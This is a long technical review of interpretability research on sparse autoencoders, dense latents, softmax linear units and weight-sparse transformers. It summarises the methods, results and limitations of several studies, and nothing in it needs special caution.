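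The researchers also trained a second model that differed only in its random starting weights. The activations of one latent in its dictionary had a correlation of 0.91 with those of latent 3,450. The two latents' effects on the output had a correlation of only 0.23 across the vocabulary. Both latents raise the probability of Arabic tokens, but their small effects on thousands of other tokens are mostly unrelated, as one would expect from interference.

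### Are easily named features typical?

Features with obvious names make good illustrations, so published examples may not represent the rest of a dictionary. Drawing features at random and rating them all avoids this problem. In the study by Bricken and colleagues, Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated a sample of 162 features and neurons under blinded conditions. For each one, he scored examples from several ranges of activation strength, 412 ranges in total. A score of 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. The maximum was 14, with points for his confidence in the interpretation, its specificity, and how well the strongest tokens and the effects on the output agreed with it. The median was 12 for the features and 0 for the neurons.

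Features also did better than neurons in larger automated tests. In the simulation test, Claude predicted activations significantly better for features than for neurons. Claude also used each unit's description to predict which tokens the unit would make more likely to come next. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

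Random sampling guards against cherry-picking only within the population sampled. Bricken and colleagues excluded 168 latents that never fired and the 292 extremely rare ones. The rare ones are about 7 percent of the latents that fire, so including them would probably not have changed the median much. The ratings also came from a single person, and up to three of the 14 points rewarded specificity, so a latent with an accurate but broad label would lose points.

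A control experiment revealed a weakness in one of the automated tests. The researchers shuffled the model's weights, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained a new autoencoder on the result. The median score for predicting activations was higher than for the trained model. Many of the new latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", and were very easy to describe. The other automated test did not share this weakness, because Claude predicted the new latents' effects on the output no better than chance.

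At about the same time, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion with different models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They worked mainly on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, of a small open model called Pythia-70M. They compared 150 features from their autoencoder with 150 each from the vector's individual dimensions, random directions, PCA and ICA. They scored each feature by simulation, in which GPT-4 described the feature from five of its strongest passages and GPT-3.5 used that description to predict activations in five other strong passages and five random ones.

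The autoencoder's features scored much higher in the early layers. By layer 4 they were about level with those from ICA, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage. Scores fell for every method when the researchers used only random passages, but the autoencoder stayed ahead, especially in the early layers. The researchers had mixed success with layers of neurons, where many latents never fired. They also skipped any feature active in fewer than 20 of 50,000 passages, so the comparison leaves out the rarest features.

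To avoid choosing favourites, they printed the first five features of one dictionary in their arbitrary order. The results show that a plausible description can still score poorly. The descriptions, with their scores in brackets, were parts of names, especially surnames (0.33), actions performed by a subject or object (−0.11), the letter W (0.55), the number 5 (0.57), and legal terms (0.19).

These studies compare autoencoder features with other directions, but they don't isolate the effect of rarity because the features differ from neurons in more than how often they fire. Cunningham and colleagues came closer by correlating interpretability scores with the shape of each feature's activation distribution. Rarely active features tend to have high kurtosis, but the correlation between kurtosis and interpretability was weak, reported as 0.24 in the text and 0.15 in a table.

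### Larger models and weaker activations

Similar features exist in much larger models. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, lists one in the open model Llama 3.1 8B with the machine-written label "various forms of the Arabic script". In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found the best-known example of a rare feature, a latent that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

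Character codes can't identify mentions of a bridge, so the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, compare about 1,000 activating passages with the label. It scored each from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly fits the highlighted text). Strong activations were almost all on references to the bridge, while weak ones included references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The Arabic latent showed a similar pattern, except that here the errors were related to the label. Templeton and colleagues consider several explanations, including that the latent's strength might represent the model's confidence or the closeness of the match, or that the autoencoder might have separated the features imperfectly.

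They found it harder to test whether the latent fires on *every* mention of the bridge, because that requires an unbiased sample of mentions. As a basic check, they used the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and this latent had the highest average activation of any latent in every case. When they fixed the latent at ten times its maximum value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

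Templeton and colleagues also selected examples that were straightforward to interpret and then followed up with a random sample. Descriptions of 100 random features predicted activations significantly better than descriptions of 100 random neurons. For 82 percent of the features they checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

Weak activations deserve more attention if they make up most of a latent's firings. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) compared labels based on the strongest examples with labels based on examples of all strengths, testing both across the whole range of activation strengths. For each of more than 500 latents, they sorted the activating passages by strength, divided them into ten equal groups, and took ten passages from each group. They added 100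 non-activating passages, so a judge with a useless label would be right about half the time.

Labels based on the strongest examples were better at ruling out passages that did not activate the latent, but they missed more of the weak activations. Their median accuracy at judging highlighted tokens was 73 percent, compared with 77 percent for labels based on all ten groups. For one latent, the strongest examples suggested the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. A wider sample also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, which suggests that the latent responds partly to spelling. The broader label raised accuracy from 80 to 95 percent.

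Wider sampling can also hide a pattern. The strongest examples for another latent were about food, often leftovers, and a label based on them was 89 percent accurate. Given a wider sample, the describing model produced a vague label about prepositions and articles that was only 57 percent accurate. Researchers therefore have to balance the risk of a label that is too narrow against the risk of one that is too vague.

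Rarity makes these tests easier in one respect. Paulo and colleagues report that most latents fire on less than 0.1 percent of the data, so random non-activating passages seldom resemble the activating ones. The judge can often tell the two apart without knowing whether a latent fires on a word everywhere or only in certain contexts. Some latents are easier to name by their effects than by the passages that activate them. One in the open model Gemma 2 9B makes words about reputation more likely, but its activating passages have no simple description.

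The same study offers some evidence about rarity itself, because the researchers also made neurons artificially sparse by counting only the most active ones on each token. Counting 32 neurons instead of 256 raised median accuracy on highlighted tokens from 59 to 62 percent in Gemma 2 9B and from 54 to 55 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders' latents reached 76 percent in Gemma and about 80 percent in Llama, so making neurons fire less often closed only a small part of the gap between neurons and latents.

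## Features that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens

If rarity makes a latent easier to name, latents that fire often should be harder. Most dictionaries contain some dense latents, a few of which fire on more than half of all tokens. Research has found that some of them track information a language model needs on every token, such as the token's position in its sentence, though researchers at first tended to dismiss dense latents as noise.

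### How scores change with firing frequency

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how interpretability varies with firing frequency in March 2025. They trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on one layer of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, at several levels of sparsity. A language model described each latent from example passages, then used the description to estimate the latent's highest activation in each new passage. The score was the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values. Average scores fell as firing frequency rose, at every level of sparsity.

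The test itself may cause part of this decline. Much of a rare latent's score comes from distinguishing passages that activate it from passages that don't. Few passages leave a dense latent inactive, so the judge has to rank passages by how strongly they activate it, which is harder.

Smith and colleagues also argued that the usual average of these scores is misleading, because it counts every latent once. A hundred dense latents hardly affect the average of 131,000, yet they make up a large part of what a researcher sees on any given token. The researchers therefore weighted each latent's score $s_i$ by its firing frequency $p_i$:

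$$\frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The denominator is the L0, so the result is the average score over all firings.

To show why this matters, they imagined a deliberately bad dictionary for vectors with *N* dimensions. It uses *N* latents to rebuild the whole vector, and the rest each fire on one pair of words. Suppose it has 100,000 latents, of which 4,000 rebuild the vector, fire half the time and score 0. The other 96,000 score 0.9 and each fire on one token in 100,000. The ordinary average is 0.86, which looks excellent. But about 2,000 latents are active on a typical token, and only about one of them scores above 0, so the average weighted by how often each latent fires is below 0.001.

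In the real autoencoders, the unweighted averages showed no clear pattern, but the weighted averages fell in nearly all types as L0 rose. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar but smaller effect, based on GPT-4o's ratings of 100 random latents from each autoencoder. For the type that keeps the *K* largest latents, the average rating fell from over 4.0 at an L0 of 48 to about 3.7 at an L0 of 72. Two older types scored lower but stayed roughly level, and the study's own design stayed above 4.4. The choice of design therefore mattered more than L0 over this range.

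Two studies of other kinds of model also found frequent latents harder to interpret. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, examined a model that turns each passage into one vector for matching with search queries. They describe the latents that fire on many passages as abstract and less interpretable. For example, a passage about prices and incomes in the 1960s strongly activated a latent labelled "Definitions and concept distinctions in text". The researchers then multiplied each activation by a weight that is smaller for more common latents, a standard technique in search. This latent's value dropped from 4.94 to zero, so it must fire on practically every passage. A latent for financial benchmarks around 1960 then ranked first. The common latent's label may be accurate, but it hardly distinguishes one passage from another.

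Park and colleagues compared whole dictionaries rather than scoring latents by frequency. A language model had to find the one passage out of ten that did not activate a given latent. It succeeded 86 percent of the time with 32 active latents per passage and 76 percent with 128. The average firing frequency in these dictionaries was 0.1 to 0.5 percent, so interpretability can decline well before latents become dense.

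The other study concerns Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. Its latents fire on residues, the individual amino acids in a protein chain. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) showed a language model five stretches of protein, four that activate a latent and one intruder, and asked it to pick the intruder. They report that almost no high-frequency latent had a clear interpretation. Among less frequent latents, only 17 of 141 passed the test, so lower frequency was far from sufficient to make a latent interpretable.

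Two details of this study limit what it shows about frequency. The autoencoder keeps 256 of its 2,048 latents active on each residue, so the average latent is active on 12.5 percent of residues and would count as dense in a language model. The judge also relied mainly on which amino acids it saw. It found the intruder in 34 percent of trials, while a simple rule that compared only amino acids found it in 36 percent. A latent that fires on a third of residues has to respond to several of the twenty amino acids, so this judge would probably fail it regardless of what the latent tracked.

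In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) found that latents that fired on more images had higher clarity in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They trained autoencoders with 30,000 latents, of which 64 are active per image, and measured a latent's clarity by how similar its 20 most activating images were to one another. The researchers noted that their result contradicts the common assumption about sparsity.

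The two results may concern different frequency ranges. The average latent in the CLIP study fires on 0.2 percent of images, so the study mostly compares rare latents with very rare ones. The clarity measure may also give higher scores to frequent latents. If a latent fires on only 20 images, its top 20 include its weakest activations, whereas if it fires on 2,000, its top 20 are the strongest one percent. In one CLIP model, clarity correlated at 0.75 with the strength of those 20 activations, much more strongly than with firing frequency. The measure also excludes everything below the top 20, where a dense latent would be hardest to interpret.

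Features may be easiest to interpret at some intermediate frequency. Bricken and colleagues could interpret almost none of the features that fired on fewer than one token in a million, and the DeepMind scores decline towards the most frequently active features. No study here applied the same test across the whole range of frequencies.

### Why a sparsity penalty allows dense latents

L0 depends only on the average firing frequency, so a penalty on it increases by the same amount for each firing, whichever latent fires. If the activation vectors vary along one direction on nearly every token, a latent for that direction can fire constantly and still lower the total loss, as long as each firing reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty.

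Smith and colleagues changed the penalty so that frequent latents pay more per firing. Apart from constants, the new penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right),$$

where $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra charge becomes important. With $p_0$ at 0.1, a latent that fires on one token in a thousand pays 1 percent more per firing than under the old penalty. A latent that fires on half of all tokens pays six times as much. The researchers also considered penalising only the squared frequencies, but that would charge very rare latents almost nothing and push all latents towards the same frequency.

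The new penalty largely eliminated high-frequency latents and left the rest of the distribution almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse at the same L0. Autoencoders trained with the new penalty tended to have better frequency-weighted scores than those trained with the ordinary one, though another type of autoencoder did best at low L0. Above a certain L0, the new autoencoders' weighted scores rose with L0, contrary to the usual trend, and the researchers had no good explanation.

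They were unsure whether this was an improvement, partly because the penalty might only divide a dense latent into several less frequent ones that are just as hard to interpret. Such a split does lower the total penalty. With $p_0$ at 0.1, a latent that fires on 40 percent of tokens incurs a penalty of 2.0λ. If five latents divide its firings equally, each fires on 8 percent of tokens, so none counts as dense, and their combined penalty is only 0.72λ.

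### Do dense latents come from the network or the autoencoder?

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, by Xiaoqing Sun, Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues, tests whether training produces dense latents regardless of the data. The researchers trained an autoencoder on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and identified the subspace that its dense latents span. They then removed that subspace from every activation vector and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. Almost no dense latents formed, which suggests that they depend on the data. When the researchers instead removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents formed as before. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents also stabilized early in training, so longer training did not make them disappear.

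The experiment shows that dense latents come from something in the network's activations, but not that the network uses it or that each dense latent corresponds to one feature. An autoencoder can reduce its reconstruction error by covering any direction in which activations vary a lot, whether or not that variation affects the network's output.

Most of the densest latents form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues looked for each latent's closest opposite and scored the pair on a scale where 1 means exactly opposite in both the encoder and the decoder. Most latents that fire on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. In a workshop paper on the same subject, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, they report that the two latents in a pair never fire together.

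These pairs differ from the antipodal pair in the toy model, in which two separate features share one dimension. Here a single quantity probably takes both positive and negative values, and the autoencoder needs one latent for each sign. For example, if the quantity is position in a sentence relative to the average, one latent fires on early tokens and the other on late ones, and each is active about half the time. Either latent alone shows only part of the scale, and the cutoff may have no meaning.

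The workshop paper also compared autoencoders trained from different random starting points. Their dense latents spanned a consistent subspace, but the individual latents differed. This may be because the sparsity penalty hardly favours the right axes when features are active about half the time, as in the earlier calculation with two coefficients. A single latent may therefore mix several dense features, and a researcher could fail to name any of the latents even if the subspace they span has a clear meaning.

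### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun and colleagues examined published autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 16,000 latents, to find out what dense latents track. They defined six classes, each with an automatic test.

| Class | What the latents appear to track | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
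| Context-binding | Whichever of a text's main ideas is currently active | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go in the intended direction |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | More than 0.2 on a measure of overlap with the ten weakest output directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most promoted, or most suppressed, start with the same character |
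| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to function words | The word class predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

The position latents are the easiest to understand. Predicting a full stop requires tracking how far into the sentence the text has got, so this information is relevant at every token. Latents for position in a sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10, while those for position in the whole text appear throughout the model. The paragraph latents did not respond when the researchers inserted artificial line breaks, which suggests that these latents track the text's real structure.

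The meaningful-word latents are mostly in the early layers. No single part of speech predicted their firing well enough, so the researchers grouped several together, and the combined category reached an AUC of about 0.8 for many latents. A dense latent can thus have a simple description that is easy to overlook, because its examples contain all sorts of nouns, verbs and adjectives that have only one thing in common, which is that they aren't words like "the" or "of".

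The alphabet latents are dense only in the last layer, where the test found 114 of them. Of these, 21 fire on more than a tenth of tokens. They make up 20 percent of the layer's dense latents, so only about 105 of the 16,000 latents in the dictionary are dense. Together, those 105 account for at least ten of the latents active on an average token. One alphabet latent fires on 16 percent of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Others cover longer beginnings and fire much less often, such as a latent for tokens that begin with "br", which fires on 0.6 percent of tokens.

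In the model's last step, a matrix converts the final activation vector into a score for every possible next token. Nullspace latents line up with directions that this matrix almost ignores, even though the final activation vectors have large components along them. At layer 25, only 0.4 percent of latents line up this way by the researchers' test. Three quarters of those are dense, and this subset makes up 40 percent of all dense latents in the layer.

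The activating examples of nullspace latents are hard to interpret, and the tokens they promote are mostly meaningless fragments that the model rarely saw in training. But some of these latents affect how certain the model is about the next token. Before computing the token scores, the model divides its internal vector by the vector's overall size. A large component in a direction that the scores ignore therefore shrinks everything else and makes the scores more even. When Sun and colleagues removed one pair of these latents, the model's predictions became more certain. When they removed the pair but kept the divisor at its original value, the effect was much smaller, as this explanation predicts. Removing some other nullspace latents had a negligible effect.

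The principal-component class describes latents by their geometry, and these latents generally have no obvious meaning. A pair of dense latents reconstructs most of the direction with the greatest variance, but the other dense latents do not simply reconstruct the next few highest-variance directions.

Even with this class included, the researchers explained less than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Their tests use approximate cut-offs, and a few latents pass more than one test. Almost all of the classification comes from one model with one dictionary size per layer.

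### Latents whose meaning changes with the text

Context-binding latents are a more basic problem for the dictionary analogy, which gives each entry one fixed meaning. These dense latents, found in the middle layers, fire on long runs of consecutive tokens. Within one text, the runs often share a specific topic, but the topic changes from text to text. For example, one latent in layer 12 fires on facts about a casino in one passage, while its opposite fires on the search for a buyer. In another passage, the first fires on healthcare and the second on a press conference.

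The same thing happened when a language model described the first of these latents. Given five examples from a single text, the model produced specific descriptions, such as the *Beautiful Creatures* book series, the band Greta Van Fleet, or the effects of trauma on children. Given five examples from different texts, it produced vague descriptions, such as lists of related items. The usual procedure for naming a latent pools examples from many texts, so it would produce only vague descriptions.

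Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair works like a register, a place that holds whichever idea is currently active. It is roughly like the pronoun "she", which refers to different people in different stories but usually to the same person for a stretch of one story. Alternatively, each latent may have a single abstract meaning that nobody has put into words, and the specific descriptions may just happen to fit a few examples from one text.

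To distinguish these explanations, the researchers steered Gemma 2 2B. They gave it texts of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent in a pair fired. The model then continued each text three times, once normally and once steered towards each latent. To steer towards a latent, the researchers removed the pair's shared direction from the activations and added that latent back at twice the activation it had shown in that text. A language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear.

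For several pairs, most of the changes in judgement went in the intended direction. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5 percent did, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if steering had no effect. The researchers then had continuations judged against phrases from other texts. In the eleven highest-scoring pairs, the share of unclear judgements rose from 2–5 percent to 53–80 percent.

The steering result is good evidence that these directions influence which topic the model continues with. The comparison with other texts is weaker evidence that their meaning changes from text to text, because a continuation about a casino will resemble phrases from the same article more than phrases from an unrelated one even if the latent has one abstract meaning throughout. Sun and colleagues accept that they can't rule out such a meaning, and present the register as a possibility. If the register idea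 is right, no single label for such a latent could be both specific and correct, however many examples a researcher collected.

### Dense features in a dictionary of 30 million

Dense latents might result from a dictionary that is too small, because a larger one could split a broad category into many narrow ones. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Brian Chen and Josh Batson examined a much larger dictionary, the 30 million features of a cross-layer transcoder. This relative of the sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce what a network's layers compute instead of rebuilding a single activation vector.

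Chen and Batson looked at the ten features that fire most often and found a plausible interpretation for six, including features for content words, line breaks, commas, and places where a sentence or clause could end. They were surprised that such features had survived in so large a dictionary, so they suspect that all ten have some interpretable role. The evidence is informal, since two researchers proposed the interpretations by inspecting the features, and Anthropic asks readers to treat updates like this one as they would preliminary results at a lab meeting.

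The transcoder's features did not form opposite pairs. The two with the most nearly opposite meanings fired on tokens unlikely to end a sentence and tokens that might end one, but their directions had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. Chen and Batson point out that there was no reason to expect such pairs. An autoencoder has to reconstruct both positive and negative values of a quantity, while a transcoder represents operations, and two operations that apply in opposite situations need not have opposite effects. The autoencoder is therefore partly responsible for the pairing, even if the underlying information comes from the network.

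### Whether to remove dense latents

The case for removing dense latents is mainly practical. They are active so often that they appear in the analysis of almost any text, and most have no known meaning. The DeepMind team adopted this approach in its next set of public autoencoders, for the Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a main penalty that holds L0 near a chosen target and a secondary penalty specifically for high-frequency latents.

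Sun and colleagues object that such penalties discourage latents that represent real information in the model. If a model represents position on every token, an autoencoder without dense latents has to leave that information out or spread it over many rarer latents. Smith and colleagues measured a small loss in reconstruction, which suggests that much of the information is spread out. Sun and colleagues would prefer methods that set aside part of the autoencoder for dense subspaces, so that sparsity is required only where the features are sparse.

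The two sides disagree more about what to do than about the facts. Smith and colleagues wrote that dense latents might represent meaningful directions that nobody has yet interpreted, and that some might be legitimate and others not. Sun and colleagues don't claim that every dense latent is meaningful. A penalty based on frequency alone can't separate the meaningful latents from the rest, because a position feature and a noisy mixture may fire equally often.

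Low interpretability scores can't separate them either. The scores depend on whether a describer can guess a latent's role from a few passages. This is hard for a dense latent, partly because no property can be much more common among its examples than in text generally. It's also hard when the examples don't show the relevant property. For example, an alphabet latent affects the first letter of the *next* token, and a nullspace latent can affect the model's certainty without favouring any particular word.

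Researchers identified most of these roles by testing a specific hypothesis on a large amount of text or on the model's weights. The position test, for example, used 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Frequent firing helps in tests on text because even a short text contains many tokens on which the latent is active and many on which it isn't. A dense latent can therefore be hard to name from examples but easy to recognise once someone thinks of the right property. Nobody has yet found that property for more than half of the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B, but they may still have a function.

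## Networks trained to be sparse

Paulo and colleagues found that neurons became slightly easier to describe when they counted only the most active ones. However, those networks could use all their neurons during training. If sparsity itself makes neurons interpretable, a network trained to be sparse from the start should have neurons that are easy to interpret.

A network can be sparse in its activations or its weights. When its activations are sparse, few neurons are active on each token, so a researcher has fewer neurons to interpret for that token, but each neuron may connect to every neuron in the next layer. Sparse weights leave each neuron with few incoming and outgoing connections, though it may be active on every token.

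### One active neuron at a time

The most extreme form of activation sparsity allows only one neuron in a layer to be active at a time. Bricken and colleagues trained language models this way before they settled on sparse autoencoders, which work on a network that is already trained. Such a one-neuron-at-a-time layer can't have superposition, because no other active neuron can interfere with the first, but its neurons could still be polysemantic.

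For example, suppose a text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each is followed by its own token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Training minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token.

If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when the neuron is on. When it is off, the model has to divide its prediction equally among the other three tokens. If the neuron fires on A or B, the model always has two tokens to choose from. The losses are

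$$\text{A only: } \tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82, \qquad \text{A or B: } \tfrac12 \ln 2 + \tfrac12 \ln 2 \approx 0.69.$$

Training therefore prefers the neuron with two meanings.

Without the neuron, the loss would be ln 4, or about 1.39. A neuron that fires with probability *q* lowers the loss by −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*), the information carried by the neuron's state. This reduction is greatest when the neuron fires half the time. Cross-entropy therefore favours a neuron that fires often in this example, and the neuron can fire often only by combining features.

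Squared error doesn't have this effect. Suppose the loss is instead the sum, over the four tokens, of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 for the correct token, 0 for the others). If the neuron fires only on A, the loss is zero a quarter of the time and otherwise (2/3)² + 2(1/3)² = 2/3, for an average of 1/2. If it fires on A or B, the loss is always (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2. The two options tie. If A is somewhat more common than the rest, squared error favours the neuron with one meaning, while cross-entropy still favours the mixture:

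| Neuron fires on | Cross-entropy, all features at 25% | Squared error, all features at 25% | Cross-entropy, A at 34% and the rest at 22% | Squared error, A at 34% and the rest at 22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| A or B | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would produce a language model whose neurons each have a single meaning, because language models are trained with cross-entropy. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem because they minimise squared error.

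The argument depends on a shortage of neurons. With four neurons in the example, each feature could have its own, and the loss would be zero. Consistent with this, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) finds that a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme sparsity in a language model that keeps only the most active neurons in each layer. The neurons in its main model have a high average score for automated interpretability, 0.866. High scores tend to be easier to achieve for rarely active units, so this average doesn't show that every neuron has a single meaning. The results do suggest that sparse activations can make neurons easier to interpret when the layer is wide enough.

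### Softmax linear units

Anthropic had tried a milder form of activation sparsity shortly before its work on toy models. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the function that determines how strongly each neuron fires. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each value by its softmax, which is its share of the total after exponentiation:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

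Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature concentrated in one neuron keeps most of its strength, while one spread over many neurons shrinks. The researchers hoped this would lead the network to represent each feature with its own neuron.

To test this, team members looked at about 20 passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model it came from. After one or two minutes, they judged whether a single rule explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from each model. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35 percent of neurons passed in the ordinary models and about 60 percent in those trained to be sparse. In the largest models, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the difference was smaller, at 33 and 42 percent. The researchers didn't know why, but suggested that larger models may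 represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes.

SoLU alone also made the models worse, by as much as making them 30 to 50 percent smaller would have. The researchers recovered the loss by adding a LayerNorm, which subtracts the average from a vector and divides the result by its standard deviation. However, LayerNorm can undo SoLU's suppression of spread-out patterns. SoLU turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), and (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), so the concentrated pattern is about seven times as large as the spread-out one. After LayerNorm, both have the same overall size. A feature spread over several neurons can therefore be almost invisible in the activations that researchers inspect but still strongly affect the next layer.

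There was some evidence that this happened. In an informal, unblinded check, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand more neurons, but they warned that it could create a false sense of having found all the features.

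They later became more pessimistic about the test, because a network trained to make its strong activations cleaner can still mix features in its weak ones. The experiment therefore supports the claim that mild activation sparsity gives more neurons an obvious theme in their top examples, but it doesn't show that those neurons have only one meaning.

### Weight-sparse transformers

The best-known test of sparse weights is *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which OpenAI published in November 2025. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code, using the standard transformer design but forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all weights in use and gradually reduced the share they kept to its target. In the sparsest models,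 about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers also imposed mild activation sparsity, with about a quarter of the units active at each point.

The researchers measured interpretability by how few connections a network needed to do a simple task, rather than by how well someone could describe a neuron. They wrote 20 such tasks, including predicting whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of units and the connections between them, that could still do it with every other unit frozen at its average value. They then counted the circuit's connections.

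Circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. Removing only a circuit's units from the network severely damaged performance on the circuit's task, so the network depended on those units.

The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 units and 9 connections. One unit in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines the model's prediction.

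A circuit for nested lists provided a stronger test because the researchers could use it to predict mistakes. The model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. This average should become too small in a long list, and Gao and colleagues found that the full model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could also make the model close a flat list with two. The unit that carries this average represents nesting depth by how strongly it fires, so a label describing only when it fires would omit information the circuit uses.

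### Do small circuits have readable units?

Circuit size is an indirect measure of interpretability. A circuit with few connections can still contain polysemantic units, and Gao and colleagues report that many of theirs do, especially those for more complex tasks. Concepts are often spread over several units that also do other things, though much less than in dense models. The researchers interpreted only three circuits in detail, and chose those three because the circuits looked simple.

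The search can also find a circuit that the network doesn't use. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, counted here in units rather than connections. But when Drori replaced the correct pronouns "he" and "she" with the nonsensical answers "is" and "when", the search still found a circuit that was over 95 percent accurate. It had about 30 units, compared with about 10 for the real task.

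Another of Drori's tasks used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. In the examples used for the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by looking only at the second name and choosing the other gender. The full model was right 81 percent of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Many of the circuits did, and failed on those sentences. Drori considers this a flaw in the search for circuits and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. (Drori set the removed units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used their averages, which may be more faithful.)

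Counting weights can also make a sparse network look simpler than it is. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70 or 90 percent of the weights from a trained image classifier, then trained it further to recover accuracy. The circuits for individual image classes had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, respectively, but only because the whole network had fewer. These circuits contained slightly more units than before, and individual neurons were no better at separating one class from the rest. This doesn't contradict the OpenAI result, because Zhang removed far fewer weights and did so after the network had learned to use them.

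In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To pass, a rule had to cover at most half of all positions and work reliably on new text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied also had to undo at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else no more than 25 percent.

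| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model with the same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they have the same architecture and training text. It is good evidence that sparse weights make individual connections easier to interpret. Most nonzero weights still failed the test, but the rules could describe only nearby tokens, so weights with more complex roles had little chance of passing. The rules also describe when a weight matters without explaining what it contributes.

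### Combining the two kinds of sparsity

Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser also made activations sparser in a part of the network where they were not directly constrained. More values were near zero, and a few were large. Some additional activation sparsity improved the trade-off between capability and circuit size, but too much made it worse. With sparse weights, a model could also have more active units before its features became polysemantic. Limiting a unit's connections can therefore make units easier to interpret even if they are not rarely active, because the network has more difficulty spreading one concept over many units.

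Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from zeros scattered among them. For a network of a given size, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as difficult.

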